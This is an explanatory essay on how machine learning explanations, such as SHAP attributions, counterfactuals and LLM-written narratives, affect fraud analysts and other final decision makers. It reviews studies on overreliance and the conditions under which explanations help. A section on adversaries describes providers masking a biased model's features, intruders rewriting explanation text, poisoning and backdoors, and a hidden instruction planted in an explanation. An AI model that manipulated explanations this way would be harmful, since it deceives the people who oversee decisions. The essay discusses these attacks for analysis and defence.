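# Explaining machine learning decisions to the people who make the final call in adversarial settings

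## What is a decision summary, and who might want it to mislead?

A decision summary is a short account of a machine learning model's output that a person reads before deciding what to do about it. It gives the output, the reasons for it, the evidence behind those reasons and some indication of how uncertain the output is. The reader, or final decision maker, has the authority to accept or reject the model's recommendation. Fraud analysts at banks, security teams and military staffs work from such summaries.

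In a hypothetical case, a bank's fraud model scores a transfer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank holds every transfer that scores above 0.5, so an analyst must either block this one or release it. The customer has never paid this payee before, the order came from a device that is new to the bank, and the amount is unusual for the account. The analyst did not build the model, cannot inspect it, and has other transfers waiting.

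*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. Each week the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. Each case that scores above the bank's threshold of 0.8 goes to an analyst with its score and a few sentences about the reasons for it, and the analyst makes the final decision.

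*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes a chain in which a model takes an input and produces a prediction and an explanation, and a human reads both and decides. At the invented bank, the input is the record of the transfer, the prediction is the score of 0.82 with its recommendation to block, and the explanation is the reasons given in the summary. Only the analyst's decision determines whether the money moves. The prediction and the explanation can fail separately. The summary may accurately explain how the model reached a wrong score, or it may give reasons that have little to do with how the model reached a correct one.

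### The forms an explanation can take

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output, so the analyst sees a number beside "new payee", "new device" and "unusual amount". A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, for example that the transfer would have gone through if the customer had used a known device. An explanation by similar cases shows the analyst earlier transfers with the same pattern and what the bank later learned about each. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) classes these as example-based explanations, which justify an output by the input's similarity to typical members of a category. A narrative explanation gives the reasons in prose, and a language model now usually writes it.

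Systems often combine several forms of explanation. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a detector for fraud in after-hours business deposits. It pairs feature attributions with a counterfactual measure of how much removing a given counterparty from the payment network would change the probability of fraud. A language model then turns the numbers into text for fraud officers who have no training in machine learning.

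Early versions of the OCBC system showed analysts charts of attributions, which they found slow to interpret. The language model might turn an entry such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34" into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". But it works from the list of attributions, without access to the classifier, so each narrative restates attributions that are themselves an account of the classifier's decision. When Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 20 confirmed mule cases, the most common faults were exaggerating attribution values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading what a credit-to-debit ratio means. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes the general risk as text that is plausible without being faithful. Fluent writing is not evidence of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reports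 what actually produced the model's output.

### A worked attribution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method of feature attribution. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's score and a baseline score.

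The calculation needs the model's score for every combination of features. In the example, a feature is "absent" when the transfer has the ordinary value instead, meaning a payee the customer has paid before, a known device, or a usual amount. The score is 0.10 with all three features absent. It is 0.20 with only the new payee, 0.25 with only the new device, and 0.15 with only the unusual amount. It is 0.60 with payee and device, 0.30 with payee and amount, 0.35 with device and amount, and 0.82 with all three. The difference to divide among the three features is therefore 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72.

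The method adds the features one at a time and credits each with the rise in score it causes. If the payee is added first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.20, so the payee's credit is 0.10. If it is added last, the score rises from 0.35 to 0.82, so its credit is 0.47. There is no reason to prefer one order over another, so the method averages each feature's credit over all six.

| Order of adding | New payee | New device | Unusual amount |
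|---|---|---|---|
| payee, device, amount | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| payee, amount, device | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| device, payee, amount | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| device, amount, payee | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| amount, payee, device | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| amount, device, payee | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.273** | **0.323** | **0.123** |

Before rounding, the three averages sum to exactly 0.72. In general notation, with F for the set of features and v(S) for the score when only the features in S are present, the share of feature i is

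$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that, among rules that add up one number per feature, only this one has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the shares and the baseline sum to the score. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. Consistency means that a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

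The number of scores needed doubles with each feature. Three features need only eight, but OCBC's model has 280 features. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models made of many decision trees, gets exact values without trying every combination, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) calls it close to a default choice for one popular family of fraud models. When features are absent, SHAP proper averages the model's output over the values they might have taken, rather than substituting a single ordinary value. The usual shortcuts for doing this treat features as independent. Fraud features seldom are, since a thief who takes over an account tends to bring a new device and a new payee together, and this correlation can distort the shares.

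LIME, the other well-known attribution method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that formula serve as the attributions.

Even correct Shapley values are easy to misuse. With a familiar payee, the transfer would have scored 0.35 and passed. But an analyst might try to estimate that score by subtracting the payee's Shapley value, 0.273, from the original score of 0.82. The result, 0.547, is still above the threshold, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the transfer would not have passed. Subtraction fails here because the payee and device interact. Alone, they raise the baseline by 0.10 and 0.15 respectively, but together they raise it by 0.50, and the averaging used to calculate Shapley values spreads that joint effect over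 both.

A counterfactual explanation avoids the mistake because it reports a score the model actually gives. If the device were known, the score would be 0.30 and the transfer would pass. But the transfer would also pass if the payee were known. Whoever writes the summary picks which of the two to report, and an analyst who reads only about the device may call the customer to ask about a phone and never ask who the payee is.

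### One decision or a whole model, readable or not

These explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one transfer. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all transfers, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's attributions over many cases. At OCBC, the global ranking put the customer's age first, with older customers tending to score higher. An analyst who reads one case at a time may repeatedly see age in the list of reasons without learning that it is the most influential feature overall. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) raises the same problem with narratives, which rely mainly on local evidence and so may omit patterns in the model's overall behavior, as well as relevant context about the transaction.

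Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023), classifies linear regression and decision trees as white-box models, which are readable in this way, and neural networks and random forests as black boxes. A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact by a method such as SHAP or LIME.

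In the invented transfer example, only two of the eight scores exceed 0.5, the 0.60 and the 0.82, and in both cases the payee and the device are new. For these three features, the bank's system is therefore equivalent to a rule that holds a transfer if both the payee and the device are new. The amount never changes the decision the analyst has to deal with, but it still has a share of 0.123 because the attribution explains the score rather than the decision. Real models with hundreds of features rarely reduce to such a simple rule, and banks have reasons for moving away from rules. Zhang and colleagues report that tight rules let skilled mules through and loose ones give analysts too many false alarms.

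### Where explainable AI came from

Researchers worried about explanation well before they had opaque models. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the idea to John McCarthy in 1958. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that applied rules written by people to advise physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's retrospective, says that a command for displaying the current rule began as a debugging aid. The group then had the rules translated into English, and soon a physician could type WHY to move up the chain of reasoning and HOW to move back down. The retrospective lists five reasons for wanting this facility: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It includes persuasion because physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so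 they must understand why the advice is appropriate and "sometimes be persuaded" that it is.

The abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, goes back to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which describes a training game for US Army officers. After a mission, the player could click on a simulated soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what his platoon was doing. Like MYCIN, the game ran on structures that people had written and could therefore trace. Machine learning models are harder to trace because they learn from data instead.

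DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with a programme that made the term popular. Gunning briefed prospective bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the four years of research began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define an explainable AI system as one that gives users its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it will behave in future. Eleven teams built systems. Some altered neural networks to make their features easier to explain, some developed models with a more readable structure, and some probed a finished model from outside, as LIME does. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

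DARPA's explainable AI programme was aimed at end users, particularly intelligence analysts. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning recalled an analyst whose software recommended items for investigation. She had to put her name on whatever went forward, and she, not the algorithm, would be blamed for a mistake. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme's teams later ran user studies with 12,700 participants and found, among other things, that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for people to need them.

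Law also created a need for explanations. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which includes rights concerning automated decisions, with making this need prominent. The people whom decisions concern thus became another audience for explanations.

### Relying on the model, and relying on it too much

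Gunning told TechTalks that users should come away with "a much more calibrated idea of how to use the AI", rather than blind trust or blind mistrust. The behavior this aims for is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose the flagged transfer is genuine, and the customer has simply bought a new phone and is paying a builder's deposit. An analyst who blocks it has overrelied on the model. If a thief has the customer's password and the analyst, weary of false alarms, lets the transfer through, the analyst has underrelied on it. The bank can't tell from a good overall record which mistake an analyst tends to make. If the model is right nine times in ten, an analyst who accepts every recommendation without reading it will have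 the same accuracy and add nothing to the model's decisions.

The analyst needs to know how far to trust a score of 0.82. A model's scores are calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 82 per cent of transfers that score about 0.82 should turn out to be fraud. Raw model scores are often not calibrated, and OCBC applies a statistical correction to its own.

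Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, and to miss what the machine did not flag. An analyst shows the first tendency by blocking the builder's deposit after the customer has credibly confirmed the payment by telephone. The second is harder to notice because a case that scores below the threshold produces no alert, and so no summary. In tests on past data, roughly one in five of OCBC's true mule cases scored below the threshold. Better explanations cannot help with such cases because analysts never open them.

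### Who might want the summary to mislead

The errors discussed so far have been unintentional. Fan and colleagues observe that earlier research attributed distorted trust to model errors or innocent design flaws. In fraud, security and war, someone benefits when the final decision maker is wrong, and may try to cause the mistake. Nadeem and colleagues include adversaries among the users of explanations, and they criticize some security research for giving explanations to analysts in ways that also reveal those explanations to attackers. An adversary can act at three points in the chain leading to the final decision.

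The provider runs the model and issues the explanation. It may be the firm that sold the bank its fraud detector, or the bank itself when the reader is an auditor. A provider controls the model, the method of explanation, the wording, and the choice of which true counterfactual to print. It wants to have its contract renewed or to pass its audit. Vadillo and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers explained a biased model in a way that closely matched its outputs but cited respectable features in place of the discriminatory ones. Few providers will go so far, but every provider has a reason to make its product look sensible. MYCIN's developers already counted persuasion among the purposes of explanation.

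The judged party is the person or group the decision is about. A thief who controls a customer's account wants the money released. The thief cannot edit the score or the text, but chooses the device, payee, amount and hour. Zhang and colleagues note that mule accounts often imitate legitimate customers in their early months. Explanations can help with such imitation. A thief who learns that a known device lowers the score to 0.30 will try to use the customer's own phone. Most judged parties, however, are not adversaries. A rejected borrower who learns that a higher income would have changed the result is using the same kind of explanation honestly, but the lender often cannot tell an honest borrower from an adversary.

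The intruder is a third party who tampers with the model, its sources or the explanation on its way to the reader. Fan and colleagues describe a financial assistant whose text passes through intermediate software, where an attacker can rewrite the explanation but not the model's numbers. Their attacker wants users to accept a wrong recommendation. At the invented bank, an intruder might instead want a correct one rejected, and could leave the 0.82 unchanged but add a sentence saying that the customer registered the new phone yesterday. Other intruders act before the explanation is written. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys altered inputs, poisoned training data, manipulated models and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model.

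One person may occupy two of these positions, as when a thief bribes a bank employee. The distinction still matters because a check that works against one can be useless against another. Comparing the summary with the model's actual behaviour would expose a sentence added by an intruder. The comparison is less useful against a provider who also supplies the means of making it. It doesn't help against a well-disguised thief, because the summary may accurately describe a model that the thief has fooled.

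## Do people decide better when the model explains itself?

People usually argue that giving an analyst reasons as well as a score lets her catch the model's mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving one group a model's advice, giving another group the same advice with an explanation, and counting the correct decisions in each. Comparing people who get explained advice with people who get no help doesn't test the explanation, because good advice improves decisions even if nobody reads the reasons.

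### The average effect of an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled both kinds of comparison from 27 articles. In every experiment people made yes-or-no classifications, and Haag compared the share they got right. The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

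Nearly all of the benefit of explained AI comes from the advice rather than the explanation. People with explained AI did better than people with no aid by 0.52 standard deviations, across 4,589 participants, but better than people with AI advice alone by only 0.09, across 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained AI outscores a randomly chosen unaided person about 64 times in 100, and a randomly chosen person with advice alone between 52 and 53 times in 100, when 50 would mean no difference.

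Even the pooled estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for faults such as failing to explain how people were assigned to groups or removing participants afterwards. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled estimate falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

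The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Compared with bare advice, feature attributions improved decisions by 0.11 and explanations by similar cases by 0.07, while the estimate for counterfactuals was −0.02. Differences of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.49), but the types may still differ, since the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag suggests that type is too coarse a category to matter much alone, because the same kind of explanation may help with one task and hinder another. The averages therefore give little guidance to a bank choosing between a list of attributions and a counterfactual. Haag's figures also leave out the time people took, which matters to an analyst with a queue of cases.

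### People and models together

A bank might also ask whether adding a person improves on the model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, as the analyst does at the bank.

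The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination improved on both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the model 73 per cent, and people with the model 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the model was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the model.

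Neither giving explanations nor showing the model's confidence had a significant effect on any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give these features less attention.

A later update softens the finding about explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people alone. That comparison is exploratory, and because it is between different experiments, something else about them may account for the larger gains. It also uses people alone as the baseline, which is the comparison that favors explanations in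 Haag's figures. The update covers only generative AI, so it would exclude an experiment with a conventional fraud classifier.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases into eight patterns by whether the person's own judgement, the model's advice and the final decision were right. It follows that a person given an explanation improves on the model only if she corrects more of its wrong answers than she overturns of its right ones. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a model's strong advantage discourages people from correcting it. A single accuracy figure hides both the corrections and the new errors, so an experiment on explanations needs to report results separately for cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

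### Narratives and wrong predictions

Banks such as OCBC now give their analysts prose explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 320 people recruited online. Half the participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a set amount. The others judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course.

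Participants were split into eight groups of 40, four for each task. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. For each task, one group saw only the predictions, and the other three also read the model's explanations, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant practised on six cases and then decided 20 more, rating their confidence and learning after each one whether they had been right.

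The team had predicted that persuasion would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably among the four conditions (p = 0.44), and explanations did not change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. But explanations did change how often people followed the model's predictions (p = 0.03). Neutral explanations, which gave the reasons plainly, increased reliance most clearly. Mildly persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, and reliance fell back somewhat with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found the overselling unconvincing.

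To understand why, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. When people also saw explanations, they relied more on both, and the increase was as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, or in some cases larger. The team had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it would help explain why accuracy stayed flat, since each additional wrong prediction people accept cancels the gain from an additional right one.

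Other exploratory results point the same way. About 30 per cent of participants outperformed the model when they saw only its prediction, and 31 per cent did so with neutral explanations, compared with 23 and 24 per cent with the two persuasive styles. These differences could be due to chance. The extreme style also slowed people down. GPT-4o, which wrote the narratives, is now an old model. The team ran the same prompts through newer models and saw nothing in the text to suggest that people would respond very differently, but did not repeat the experiment with them. Every narrative was a good-faith argument for a prediction the predictive model had really made, so the experiment did not test the effect of deliberately false narratives.

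*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern among 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, who used GPT-4 models to help them judge tutors' responses to students. Explanations in prose increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting the relevant words did neither. No form of explanation significantly improved performance, and all of them slowed people down.

### An accurate explanation of a biased model

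An explanation ought to help most when a model is wrong for a reason that a knowledgeable reader would reject. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

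The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians got advice from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. With this biased model, the heatmaps could mark bone outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

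Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Source of advice | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped a little. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did much worse than they would have with no AI.

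The heatmaps marked the evidence the model used, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the failure. Jabbour told the university that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A coloured patch over a collarbone shows which area influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out that the model is using it to estimate the patient's age. A sentence saying so might have worked better, but the trial tested only heatmaps.

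People may also pay very little attention to explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the incorrect answer, and 87 per cent of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

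Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It came with the easiest case, in which the suggestion matched everyone's first choice. Across the whole experiment, people spent only about half as long on suggestions they already agreed with as on others. The explanation will therefore do little to stop an adversary who can make the wrong answer look natural to both the model and the reader.

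When the AI's suggestion contradicted their first choice, people with no experience of AI who read a prose explanation switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3 per cent of the time) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). Participants with some experience of AI switched less often and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They switched 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong.

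### The accuracy at which an explanation stops helping

If an explanation makes people accept more of a model's advice, both right and wrong, its value depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that 80 of every 100 transfers flagged at the invented bank are thefts, so the recommendation to block is right 80 per cent of the time. With only the score, analysts accept 85 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation, those figures rise to 95 and 70 per cent.

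Let a be the share of recommendations that are right, R the rate at which analysts accept right ones, and W the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Analysts decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so

$$\text{accuracy} = aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

With the score alone, the analysts' accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. With the explanation, it is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. The explanation raises their accuracy by four percentage points, to above the model's own 0.80, so a bank that ran this trial would adopt it.

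Thieves then learn to use their victims' own phones. Of the 80 thefts, 60 now score below the threshold and never reach an analyst. The remaining alerts are 20 thefts and 20 genuine payments, so the recommendation to block is right only half the time. If the analysts behave as before, the explanation lowers their accuracy on these alerts from 67.5 per cent with the score alone to 62.5 per cent, even though nobody has tampered with the explanation.

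| Recommendations that are right | Accuracy with score alone | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 82% |
| Two thirds | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 62.5% |

The break-even point is where the gain on right advice equals the loss on wrong advice. The explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 0.10 and of wrong advice by 0.20, so the two balance when 0.10a = 0.20(1 − a), which gives a = 2/3. In general, writing ΔR and ΔW for the two increases,

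$$a^* = \frac{\Delta W}{\Delta R + \Delta W}$$

An explanation that raises acceptance of wrong advice more than right advice improves decisions overall only if the model is right more than half the time, and often well over half. Researchers fix the model's accuracy in an ordinary experiment, but in fraud or war an opponent can change it after the trial ends, and a bank, for example, may not notice for some time.

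Accuracy gives missed thefts and wrongly blocked payments equal weight, but a bank might not. Among the 40 alerts that remain, analysts with the explanation block 19 thefts instead of 17, but also 14 genuine payments instead of 10. The bank is still better off with the explanation if a missed theft costs it more than twice as much as a wrongly blocked payment. If acting on a wrong alert is the worse mistake, as when a crew takes a merchant ship for a hostile one, the model has to be right more than two thirds of the time for the explanation to help.

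The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when the model gets worse, but they might change. Analysts who see a run of false alarms may become warier and accept the model's outputs less often, which would limit the damage. An adversary may also favour cases where the explanation is most convincing, which would increase the damage.

### Tasks on which explanations help

There is good evidence that an explanation can improve both halves of the calculation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students, two on visual puzzles and one on verbal logic. Each visual puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver chooses the panel that completes the pattern.

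In the first puzzle study, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer, then was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

The second puzzle study divided 100 students among five conditions and used puzzles on which the AI was right 60 per cent of the time. Unaided students scored 24.6 per cent, and those with AI support scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option to the AI's answer made no reliable difference. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation found the correct solution in only 16.2 per cent of cases, compared with 37.5 per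 cent for those who saw probabilities. The differences among the forms of support narrowly missed statistical significance.

The results for verbal logic were very different. Another 80 students answered questions from the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right six times in ten. They scored 48.5 per cent with the AI's answer alone, 47.0 per cent with probabilities, 55.5 per cent with an explanation written by an expert, and 72.5 per cent with one written by a language model, well above the AI's own 60 per cent. Students given the language model's explanation accepted more of the AI's right answers than those who saw the answer alone (89.2 per cent against 62.5) and answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong (47.5 per cent against 27.5). Because both rates improved, there is no break-even point, and the explanation helps however often the AI is right, as long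 as those rates hold.

The same arithmetic applies to the puzzles. Students given explanations accepted 84.2 per cent of the AI's right answers, against 75.8 per cent for those given probabilities, but recovered from far fewer of its wrong ones. At those rates, explanations would give higher accuracy than probabilities only if the AI were right more than about 72 per cent of the time. That figure is just an illustration, since each condition had only 20 students and the two forms of support drew on different models.

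Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit a problem made of words, whereas in a visual puzzle the reader has to translate them back into shapes. They add that the studies also differed in other ways, including the model and the quality of its explanations. Another likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the argument against the text. Fraud work is less suited to explanations in this respect, because an analyst can confirm from the bank's records that the payee is new, but not whether the payee is a thief or a builder.

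Some reported successes come from studies that tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example, and it notes that incorrect advice could have different effects. In such a design, anything that makes people more likely to follow advice will look like an improvement, because the study doesn't measure how much more often they would also follow incorrect advice.

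### Lay people, short sessions and no feedback

The average results are disappointing, but supporters of explanations reasonably point out that most experiments test lay people in one short session and never tell them whether they were right. A professional who uses the same system for months might learn how useful its explanations are.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some support to the point about lay people, since participants hired through online crowdwork platforms gained less from AI than others did. But experiments with experts have not shown a large benefit from explanations either, and the clinicians misled by the biased model were professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7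 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Expertise can also lead people to override correct suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?*, experienced tutors often did this, while people with no tutoring experience followed the AI more consistently and gained more from it. Fraud and security analysts may respond differently, since their work has its own pressures and habits.

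There is more evidence for the argument about feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had a chance to learn. A typical study had a single session of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each case.

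Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 relative to the better of the human and the AI, while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.3. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes and so learn which ones to believe.

The evidence for this is thin. The gain rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways, and Berger and colleagues say their results are correlational. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues received feedback after every decision, yet explanations did not improve their accuracy. Their twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, and the analysis by Berger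 and colleagues may also have picked up a difference between studies that is unrelated to learning.

A bank can't easily give its analysts the kind of feedback that participants got in these experiments. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well when feedback is accurate and prompt, and badly when it is noisy or late. An analyst who blocks the builder's deposit may hear from an angry customer within the hour. If she releases a theft, she may not hear about it until weeks later, when the victim reads a statement, or the complaint may go to someone else in the bank. Her lessons also go out of date. An analyst who has learned over several months that "new device" is a reliable reason will keep trusting it for a while after the thieves have switched to their victims' phones.

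## What makes a summary clear and useful to the person who decides?

On average, adding an explanation helps little more than advice alone, but in a few experiments, such as the one with law school questions, it helped a great deal. The design of the explanation may account for some of the difference. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness, which people easily confuse with it. An explanation is plausible if readers find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do what they set out to do. An analyst may like a fraud alert that doesn't help her decide, so her opinion of it is weak evidence of its usefulness.

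### Contrast and selection

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explainable AI* (2017) phrases this as "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. The analyst looking at the held transfer wants to know why the model held it rather than letting it through.

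A foil shortens the answer because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, the explainer then needs only the difference between the actual case and the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that this is also less work for the questioner. In the invented transfer, the amount has a Shapley value but made no difference to the decision to hold, so the answer leaves it out. The amount would belong in the answer if the analyst asked why the score was 0.82 rather than 0.60. A summary therefore has to make clear which question it answers.

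People also rarely expect an explanation to give every cause of an event. They settle on one or two, though Miller warns that biases affect which ones they pick. He also found that causes make better explanations than probabilities do. "Most transfers like this are thefts" gives the analyst a reason to worry, but she learns more from reading that somebody added a new phone to the account last night and used it to pay a stranger. The summary should still include the probability, because the analyst needs it to judge how sure to be.

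All this describes the explanations people ask for and give, but it does not show that contrast improves decisions about a model's advice. In Haag's pooled data, counterfactual explanations, which are contrastive, did no better than advice without an explanation. Philosophers also disagree about the theory. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrast. The better argument for contrast and selection is the practical one that they limit the text to what bears on the decision.

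### Reasons the reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their example, an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit, and the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in a few seconds. Many problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve, but their solutions are quick to check.

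Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made such a check possible. In the five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a fraud detection task with feature attributions, they did not. In the remaining three, people with the AI did outperform both, but they also did so when they saw only the advice and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were sorting published experiments, so they knew the results when they judged which explanations made a check possible.

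A fraud alert is only partly verifiable, since the bank's records can confirm a reason such as "new payee" but not the recommendation itself. A useful summary would help the analyst test the recommendation by pointing to a fact that differs between thefts and genuine payments, such as what the customer says when the analyst calls a phone number the bank has had on file for years.

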